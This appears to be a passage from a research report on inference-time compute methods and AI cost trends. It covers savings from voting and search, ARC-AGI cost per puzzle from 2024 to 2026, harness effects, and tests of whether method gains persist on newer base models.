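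| Method | Year | Baseline | Base model | Times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | 2023 | Plain voting | Nemotron3-30B, on AIME | About 5 |
| REBASE tree search | 2024 | 256 samples | Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B | 6 to 7, apparently without the verifier |
| REBASE tree search | 2024 | 64 samples | Llemma-34B | 1.7, apparently without the verifier |
| Strategy chosen by difficulty (Snell and colleagues) | 2024 | Best-of-n | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 2 to 4, without the difficulty estimate |
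| Stopping rule (Komiyama and colleagues) | 2025 | Vote of 10 | GPT-OSS-20B | 3 in samples, less in tokens |
| Stopping rule (Komiyama and colleagues) | 2025 | Vote of 100 | GPT-OSS-20B | 10 in samples, less in tokens |
| DeepConf | 2025 | Vote over complete chains | An 8-billion-parameter model | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| *Calibrated Reasoning* | 2025 | Plain voting | Qwen3-32B | 1.3 |
| Prefix consistency | 2026 | Voting, at 75% of its gain | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5 |
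| Prefix consistency | 2026 | Voting, at 99% of its gain | Median of several models | 4.6 |

The factors don't grow with time. A 2023 method saved about as much as a 2026 method's median. The factors also depend heavily on the baseline. In Komiyama and colleagues' two rows, the same rule saved three times as much when the baseline was 100 votes, because most of those votes were unnecessary.

Multiplying the rows together would count the same savings more than once, because Adaptive-Consistency, DeepConf, the stopping rule and prefix consistency all save compute that plain voting wastes once the winner is fairly clear. The rows also don't represent methods in general, since most are savings that a method's inventors chose to report. For example, the verifier that Singhi and colleagues tested would have a factor of one-eighth against voting if it were included.

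Iwase and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of old and new methods by running Adaptive-Consistency from 2023, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency from 2024 and their own prefix consistency from 2026 on the same models. The newer methods were not always better. The 2024 method often did worse than plain voting, and on AIME with Nemotron3-30B the 2023 method beat prefix consistency.

However, all three are variants of voting. No study in the table compares each year's leading voting, verification, search and revision methods on one frozen model, at one score, with every cost counted. Without such a test, we can't use these figures to estimate how fast inference-time methods improve each year, or what share of a 13-fold yearly fall in cost comes from them. As a rough guide, a fivefold saving spread over the three years from 2023 to 2026 would be 1.7-fold a year, but this overstates the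 rate because the 2023 method already achieved the fivefold saving.

*The Price of Progress* measures the price of single answers, so its trend wouldn't include savings from a cheaper way of voting across samples. Those savings would help someone who already pays for many samples per question, until a newer model reaches the same score with one.

### How a price trend can mislead

Contamination can lower the price of a score without lowering the price of the ability behind it, because a small model that learns the answers from leaked benchmark questions can match a much more capable one on the test. Zhu checked nine benchmarks for contamination by testing whether newer models did unexpectedly well on them, and flagged six. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But under two of the three statistical treatments,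 it reduced the yearly fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51, which is the same as dividing the factor by which the price falls each year by 1.5 to 1.7. Under the third, the reduction was smaller and could have been zero. The rate can change even when the ranking barely does, because the rate also depends on how far apart the models are.

Prices can also be below cost. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are paying for part of the fall, since AI companies sell at a loss. A subsidy that covers a constant share of the cost wouldn't affect the trend, because it lowers the starting and ending prices by the same proportion, but a changing subsidy would. If a company charged the full cost last year and half of it this year, the price would fall by an extra factor of two with no technical cause. Open-weight prices reduce this problem but don't remove it, because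 hosts also compete on speed, and the lowest posted price may not match what the tokens cost to produce. Discounts can bias the trend in the opposite direction. Zhu's data are list prices, so if discounts for caching, batch processing or large customers grew over the period, buyers' real costs fell faster than the index.

Researchers who choose the score after seeing the data can get almost any rate of price decline. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Roodman and Bye's most extreme example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. That 725-fold fall is about 80-fold a year, six times their average. The start and end dates also matter, because prices fall in steps when new models arrive.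 Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Careful researchers fix the scores and dates in advance and report every score level they tried.

Once a large model can write good reasoning, developers can train a small one to imitate it, which is called distillation, and the small one then reaches the same score at much lower cost. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the measured fall in cost may not carry over to real work. It also expects distillation to have a limit, since models below some size are probably too small for general work as agents.

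Even an accurate trend covers only the cost of inference. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also needs retries, checks and often a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Suppose a task takes $3 of inference and $2 of human checking. If inference falls 15-fold to 20 cents and checking stays the same, the total falls 2.3-fold, from $5 to $2.20.

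## ARC-AGI cost per task, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. In July 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 89.0% at 2 cents per puzzle. The cost per puzzle fell 228,000-fold in 19 months, compared with Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year. Much of the difference is because OpenAI chose to run o3 on every puzzle 1,024 times.

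### The three versions and how ARC Prize counts cost

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same grid format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles combine more rules, and each step often depends on the result of the one before. ARC Prize (2025) reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, but the average test-taker got about 60% right.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who finished that level, so a model that needs more actions to win scores lower.

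ARC Prize calculates cost from the provider's list price per token and runs each setting once. On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, with no tools and no harness. The scores come from a "semi-private" set of puzzles, which the public can't see but which ARC Prize has to send to the AI companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, though the expensive o3 run and several later ones cost far more.

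For comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, and eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives a human cost of $17 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-1 at about 90%

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
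| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The o3 figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the DeepSeek figures are from its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) takes the other two from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

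On 100 puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. The larger run used 170 times the compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. The average wait rose only from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, which suggests that most of the samples ran in parallel. ARC Prize could only guess how o3 turned 1,024 samples into an answer, and suggested that an evaluator model guided the choice.

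### Less sampling and the 390-fold fall

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 3 points higher than o3 had a year earlier, at about 1/390 of the cost. Vahdati and colleagues write that this fall in cost "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning fewer samples run in parallel, and the token counts support this explanation.

The price of GPT-5.2 Pro puts a limit on how many tokens it can have used. Introl's *GPT-5.2* lists the ordinary GPT-5.2 at $14 per million output tokens and Pro at a higher rate that it doesn't specify. At $14, a budget of $11.64 buys about 830,000 tokens. Pro's price was higher, so it must have written fewer than that. (The prompt is only a few thousand tokens, so input hardly matters.)

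| | o3 preview | GPT-5.2 Pro | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per puzzle | 57 million | At most 830,000 | At least 69× |
| Price per million tokens | $80 | At least $14 | At most 5.7× |
| **Cost per puzzle** | **$4,560** | **$11.64** | **392×** |

On a log scale, the drop in tokens accounts for at least 71% of the fall in cost, and lower token prices for at most 29%. If Pro's price was above $80, token prices rose, and the drop in tokens accounts for more than 100% of the fall. The drop in tokens must also have come from fewer samples, because 830,000 tokens spread over 1,024 samples would leave about 800 each, far too few to reason about a puzzle and write out a grid.

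The fall in cost was still progress, because a better base model had made most of the sampling unnecessary. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% using no more tokens than 15 of o3's samples, while o3 scored 75.7% with six samples. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point, because o3's last 11.8 points accounted for nearly all of its cost. For a target of 75% instead of 88%, the starting cost is $27 per task. V4 Flash easily beat 75% for 2 cents, so the cost of reaching that score fell at least 1,300-fold in 19 months, or roughly 90-fold a year. That is much closer to the 75-fold annual rate that Roodman and Bye found just after a model first reaches a score.

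### Cheaper tokens from December 2025 to July 2026

From GPT-5.2 Pro to V4 Flash, the cost per task fell another 580-fold in under eight months. Cheaper tokens must have mattered more this time, because at $14 per million tokens, 2 cents would buy only about 1,400, and a single answer grid can have 900 cells.

The exact split depends on how many tokens V4 Flash wrote per puzzle. If it wrote 56,000, the length of one o3 sample, its price would be about 36 cents per million tokens. The 228,000-fold fall in cost since o3 would then come from using 1,024 times fewer samples and paying about 220 times less per token. On a log scale, sampling would account for 56% of the fall and token price for 44%. The share from price would be larger if V4 Flash's chain of thought were longer.

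GPT-5.2 Pro was also an expensive starting point for the comparison. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher at about a sixth of the cost. ARC Prize paid people $5 per puzzle, while o3 cost about 900 times that amount and V4 Flash about 1/250 of it.

### ARC-AGI-2, at a fixed score and at a fixed price

When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, no model could reach a useful score at any price. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at $200 per puzzle, and most other models scored zero. Comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score only becomes meaningful later that year.

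| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

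GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cost almost the same per puzzle, but GPT-5.5 made about a third as many errors. A trend in the cost of a 53% score would not show that improvement.

On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Flash beat GPT-5.2 by 8.5 points at about 1/48 of the reported cost. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, enough for at most 136,000 output tokens. If V4 Flash wrote more than about 20,000 tokens per task, which is likely at its maximum effort, lower token prices explain more of the drop in cost than shorter answers do. V4 Flash scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum. On ARC-AGI-1, its scores at the same three settings were only 5 points apart.

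Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer, matched GPT-5.5's score but cost seven times as much per task. It reasons for longer even on puzzles that don't require it. On one puzzle that ARC Prize (2025) examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

### Poetiq's lead and the next model

Poetiq is a start-up that builds software on top of other companies' models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the software has the model write a program to solve the puzzle, runs and checks the program, and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs. In the terms used earlier, this is revision with outside feedback followed by selection among parallel attempts. The method suits ARC puzzles well because each comes with solved examples, and a program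 that fails to reproduce them is certainly wrong.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the base model, Poetiq's software raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. It gained 14.5 points per tenfold increase in cost, almost three times o3's gain from extra samples on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks and starting scores differ, but feedback from failed programs probably explains some of the gap. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle.

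ARC Prize verified the refined Gemini 3 Pro's 54% score on December 5, 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% with a single call and no added software, at about a sixteenth of the cost. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2%.

Poetiq then ran its software on GPT-5.2 at the highest effort setting and scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each. The method still worked on the new model and cost less than before. Poetiq thought the highest setting was probably cheaper than the one below it because the model reached correct answers sooner. But Deep Think scored 84.6% within about two months, and GPT-5.5 later scored 85.0% for under $2 per puzzle.

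The 75% is not quite comparable with the other scores, because models can do better on public puzzles that were in their training data. Poetiq expected a drop on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The drop is probably smaller on ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize expects public and semi-private scores to be within 3 points.

### Contest entries with fixed hardware

The ARC Prize contests hold the hardware nearly constant, so comparisons between entries don't depend on list prices. Entries run without internet access, so they can't call a frontier model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires the winners to publish their code.

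NVARC won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%, and Chollet and colleagues put its cost at 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles for contest systems, or 42 cents each, so NVARC used about half the budget.

The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. ARC Prize hasn't given a cost for these entries, but we can estimate it from the contest's compute limits. The contest computer provides an average of 720 GPU-seconds per puzzle, or a fifth of a GPU-hour. That is 20 cents at a dollar per GPU-hour for its fairly modest chips. The winning score rose by 67 points in a year, while the compute for each puzzle still cost roughly 20 cents.

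Chen's system also scored higher than GPT-5.5 and cost perhaps a ninth as much per puzzle, but it only has to solve ARC puzzles. That figure also excludes the cost of training it beforehand, which may be large, as it was for NVARC. Small models improved too. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, higher than the 2025 winner's score on the private leaderboard.

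### The software around the model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 needs a harness because the model has to act many times in each game, and ARC Prize uses two. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next, and uses compaction, which summarises long conversations when they no longer fit in the context window.

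In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the standard harness, at 81.2%, so the ranking of the companies depends on the harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings. Each cost covers the whole set of games and is rounded to the nearest $100.

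| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter gave a higher score for less money at every setting. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On games solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

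More reasoning also made the adapter runs cheaper, whereas inference scaling usually raises the cost. This is probably because a model that plans badly takes more actions, and each action is another request in which it processes the history again. On tasks like this, lowering the reasoning effort can increase the cost.

OpenAI had found the same effect a few months before. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens by a factor of six.

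Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games to 95.35% with more elaborate software. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Part of that score comes from selection. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which a user without access to the scores couldn't do. Even so, the model scored 13%, 38% and 95% with the same weights, and most of that range has to come from the software.

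Comparisons across harnesses can therefore be badly misleading. TNW found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used an adapter run for Astra and a standard run for Sol. Claims about progress between the two models should instead use Astra's score on the standard harness, 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's.

### Training data, saturation and rough prices

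The most serious objection to the cost series is that newer models may have learned ARC puzzles in particular. The problem was there from the start, since OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, but ARC Prize thinks it has grown. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize can't tell whether any such training was deliberate or how much it helps. The semi-private puzzles may also have leaked a little, since every test sends them to an outside company.

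Familiarity with the format would matter most for cheap models, because a model that already knows the typical rules needs less reasoning to find the right one. V4 Flash beat GPT-5.2 Pro by 7 points on ARC-AGI-2 despite scoring slightly lower on ARC-AGI-1, but the two versions share a format, so training on one would help with the other. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the October version of DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. A two-cent model that matches o3 on the old puzzles may not match it on unfamiliar tasks.

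ARC-AGI-1 can also no longer rank the best models, because ten releases between June and November 2026 all scored exactly 98.5%. The cost of reaching that score now reflects price more than ability. Scores between 88% and 90% are below that ceiling, but small differences between them mean little. On 100 puzzles, chance alone can easily move a score by 3 points, so o3, GPT-5.2 Pro and V4 Flash are effectively tied. At o3's rate of 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3-point difference corresponds to an almost fourfold difference in cost.

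Results on individual puzzles are noisier than the averages. On the first 30 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in ARC Prize's listing, V4 Flash solved 18 at maximum effort and 18 at high effort, but it solved only 15 at both settings.

The o3 cost is the least certain number in the series. OpenAI never sold the model that ARC Prize tested, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different one, so ARC Prize estimated the cost using other models' prices. It used o1-pro's price in March 2025 and switched to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens in December 2025. One row of its table, for six samples on the public puzzles, still works out at about $600 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,024-sample run would have cost $34,200 per puzzle. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gave $20,000. The estimate could therefore be several times higher for the same 57 million tokens, so the token count is the better figure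 to compare.

The 2-cent cost is rounded and could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 cents, so even if the $4,560 is exact, the cost has fallen between about 180,000-fold and 300,000-fold since o3. Some other leaderboard costs are provisional because ARC Prize tested the models before their companies had set prices, and used the prices of related models instead.

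## Testing whether a gain survives a better base model

A better base model may already do what a method adds, and testing this requires running the same method on both the old and new models. Published results for most methods cover only one generation of base models, but Poetiq's software still raised scores when the company moved it from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.2.

### The test

1. Fix the method in advance, including its prompts, number of samples, verifier and stopping rule.
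2. Choose at least two successive base models, preferably from one company.
3. Run each model with and without the method at the same budget. Without the method, the model should be free to spend that budget in its own way, such as on a longer chain of thought.
4. Repeat this at several budgets, because a method that loses at a small budget may win at a large one.
5. Record the gain in points, and also as a share of the errors the model made without the method:

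share of errors removed = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

A method's gain in percentage points can shrink on a better base model while the share of errors it removes stays about the same. If a method raises an older model from 40% to 50%, it gains 10 points and removes 17% of the errors. If it raises a newer model from 85% to 88%, it gains 3 points and removes 20% of the errors. The gain in points is the better measure for someone who loses money on every mistake, while the share of errors removed is better for testing whether the newer model has made the method unnecessary.

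Both patterns appear in figures that *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows each harness's gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The gains are relative to mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that scored 52.8% with the older model and 64.9% with the newer one.

| Harness | Gain, older model | Gain, newer model | Errors removed, older model | Errors removed, newer model |
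|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 points | 4.1 points | 20% | 12% |
| OpenHands | 13.6 points | 5.5 points | 29% | 16% |
| "Tools" | 10.4 points | 7.5 points | 22% | 21% |

All three gains shrank when measured in points, but the leaderboard's "Tools" harness removed almost the same share of errors from both models. The leaderboard doesn't hold budgets equal, so the table is more useful for illustrating the two measures than for ranking the harnesses.

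The share of errors a method removes becomes harder to measure as models improve. A model with 85% accuracy makes 30 errors on 200 problems, so removing 20% of them instead of 10% fixes three more problems, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which no method can fix.

### Six models from the UK AI Security Institute

McFadyen and colleagues came closest to running this test. Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They added earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

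| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Complete jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair real software | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Answer medical questions | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, without multiple choice | 100 | 5 million |
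| Cyber CTFs | Find hidden text by breaking into test systems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

Each model made five runs per task under each feedback condition. Without feedback, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. With oracle feedback, it reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity benchmarks had only oracle feedback. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if another model judged three answers in a row to be the same.

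To test whether independent attempts still help, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The six models form 15 pairs, and the last column gives the number of pairs in which the newer model gained less from splitting the budget. These counts follow from the rank correlations in the paper.

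| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain | Failures removed | Newer model gained less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 points | 57% | 11 of 15 pairs |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 points | 32% | 11 of 15 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 points | 18% | 13 of 15 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 points | 7% | 12 of 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 points | 9% | 10 of 15 |

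The gain fell with release date on all five benchmarks. No single row is conclusive, since even a split as lopsided as 13 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 18 tries. The five rows are also not independent, because they share the same six models.

On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten runs than with one, so there was no gain on either measure. Opus 4.6 also did worse with ten runs on TerminalBench. These models can benefit from long runs, and each of ten runs gets only 1 million tokens, so splitting might still help them at a larger budget. Averaged over all six models, ten runs overtook one at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, which was the limit of the experiment.

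The comparison also matches token limits rather than tokens used. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. A single run therefore probably left much of its 5 million tokens unused, while ten runs each started fresh. Some of the 18.9-point gain may come from using more compute. Grading errors can't explain the gain, because two stronger judges found only one wrong answer marked as right among 2,186.

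### Reach, reliability and tokens

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the models' reach, reliability and efficiency to see what had improved. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs. The table gives the estimated change in each from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

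| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

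Extra attempts add less as a model becomes more reliable. If a model solves a task in half its runs, three runs solve it at least once 87.5% of the time, a gain of 37.5 points. If a newer model solves it in 90% of runs, three runs reach 99.9%, a gain of 9.9 points. Extra attempts add more when a newer model starts to solve hard tasks occasionally, because those are the tasks where another attempt helps most.

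### Resubmitting with and without feedback

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions it solved by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 points with it. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

Without feedback, the gain was smaller for newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, but this trend was less clear on TerminalBench and FrontierMath. With feedback, the trend almost disappeared on Humanity's Last Exam and reversed on FrontierMath, where newer models gained more. But this oracle feedback came from the answer key, which most users don't have.

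The study has other limits. It tested only six models, the newest from March 2026. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a 2.8-point gain is about a third of one task per model. All the models in the main experiment used one simple harness. The figures also measure coverage rather than the score of a single submission, though in a small pilot a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the gap between the two on some benchmarks.

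### Models that do the method's work themselves

One explanation for shrinking gains is absorption, in which the model learns during training to do what the method did. Reasoning models already check drafts and try alternatives within a chain of thought, so separate rounds of revision or search may repeat that work.

Coding agents provide some of the clearest evidence. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran the open model GLM 5.2 on a set of past machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU for each. They compared four ways to start a new attempt: from the latest attempt, from the best one, from one chosen by a rule like the one in Monte Carlo tree search, or from scratch. No strategy was significantly better than another, and the largest difference was 2.7 percentile points in the ranking against human entrants.

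A single 24-hour session in which the model chose for itself what to try next won medals significantly more often than any of the four. Brilliantov and colleagues then compared this plain session with published systems, using the same model, hardware and time. With GLM 5.2, it won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published system. The plain session fell behind on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, where the tree-search system MLEvolve led by a difference within the margin of error.

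They found in the logs that the stronger models alternated between unusual ideas and refinement without any software directing them to, which is what absorption predicts. But they didn't confirm the cause by training the same model with and without agent training, and they matched the runs on time rather than tokens. With GLM 5.2, the plain session cost about $12 in tokens and one of the published systems about $2, because the session keeps resending its growing history. The GPU cost at least $24 either way.

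A model does not always absorb the gain from a search harness. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tried to produce this absorption by putting a small model inside a harness, recording the searches, and training a model of the same size to imitate them. On bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, the imitator stayed well below the harness, no matter how they changed the training data. Imitators with more parameters caught up with the harness and then overtook it. On a modular-arithmetic task, a longer chain of thought had the same effect.

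The pattern held for a real language model. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% on competition mathematics in a harness that made 85 calls per problem. A copy trained on the transcripts levelled off at about 36% with one call per problem, but a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

Gai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, based on the problem of deciding whether a network contains a route from one point to another. A harness can solve it by asking the model one easy question at a time (is there a link from A to B?) and keeping a list of the points reached. They prove that, under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for every network in one pass, even with a short chain of thought. The proof doesn't cover the very long chains that reasoning models write. But a model that does the search itself in a longer chain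 uses more compute there, so total compute may not fall much.

### Samples that resemble each other

Voting and best-of-n depend on differences between samples, which training can reduce. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that voting over 16 samples on grade-school word problems added 24 points for a pretrained model but only 0.4 points for its reasoning-trained version. Much of that difference may be a ceiling effect, because reasoning models solve most of these problems even without voting. The same paper makes a fairer comparison between two versions of a model that both scored about 49% on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the version whose correct solutions were twice as varied, and 7 points for the other.

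Reinforcement learning is often suspected of shrinking the gain from extra attempts, since it rewards whatever already works. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found no such loss. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved about 10 percentage points more of a set of programming problems than its starting model did, at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. Extra attempts therefore gained it about as many points as before and removed a larger share of its failures.

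*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that training can shrink or enlarge the gain from repeated attempts. Most often, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems in one attempt but had lower coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning puzzle that the model rarely solved, training raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34.0% to 51.0%. Making 1,024 attempts instead of one therefore removed 31% of failures before training and 46% after it. On a set of programming problems, one mixture of training data raised coverage and another lowered it. Coverage has to be measured again after each round of training, because the one-attempt score doesn't predict it.

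Revision also makes a model's attempts less varied. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three explanations for why successive attempts, each generated with the earlier ones in context, do worse than independent ones. Limited exploration mattered most, and the models tended to copy patterns from their earlier attempts.

### A theory in which training makes sampling more useful

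Levi's mathematical model predicts that gains grow rather than shrink as the base model improves. It starts from Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the power law, which relies on a heavy tail of very hard problems, and adds the effect of training.

Each problem asks for a number, and the possible answers scatter around a true average. The scatter is wide for hard problems and narrow for easy ones. A simple linear model learns to predict the average from N training examples. At test time, each of k attempts draws one answer at random, and an attempt succeeds if the draw lands close to the trained model's prediction. After many attempts, the share of problems still unsolved is roughly proportional to

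k^(−β_eff), where β_eff = min(β, γ(N))

The constant β depends only on how common the intrinsically hard problems are. The other term, γ(N), is inversely proportional to the trained model's average squared error, so it grows with N. Early in training, many problems look hard only because the prediction is wrong. More training corrects these predictions, which shortens the tail and raises the exponent until it reaches β. After that, only the intrinsically hard problems are left, and more training no longer steepens the curve.

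Additional attempts help more when the curve is steeper. If the exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.6, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share to a quarter of its previous value instead of half. Levi's rule for dividing a budget is therefore to train until the exponent stops rising, then spend the rest on attempts.

Levi found the predicted rise and plateau in simulations, in an image-classification task, and in a small language model trained on 10 to 6,309 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. All three differ greatly from current reasoning models. The theory also assumes a perfect verifier and a fixed distribution of difficulty, though Levi notes that a stronger model may make the problems easier.

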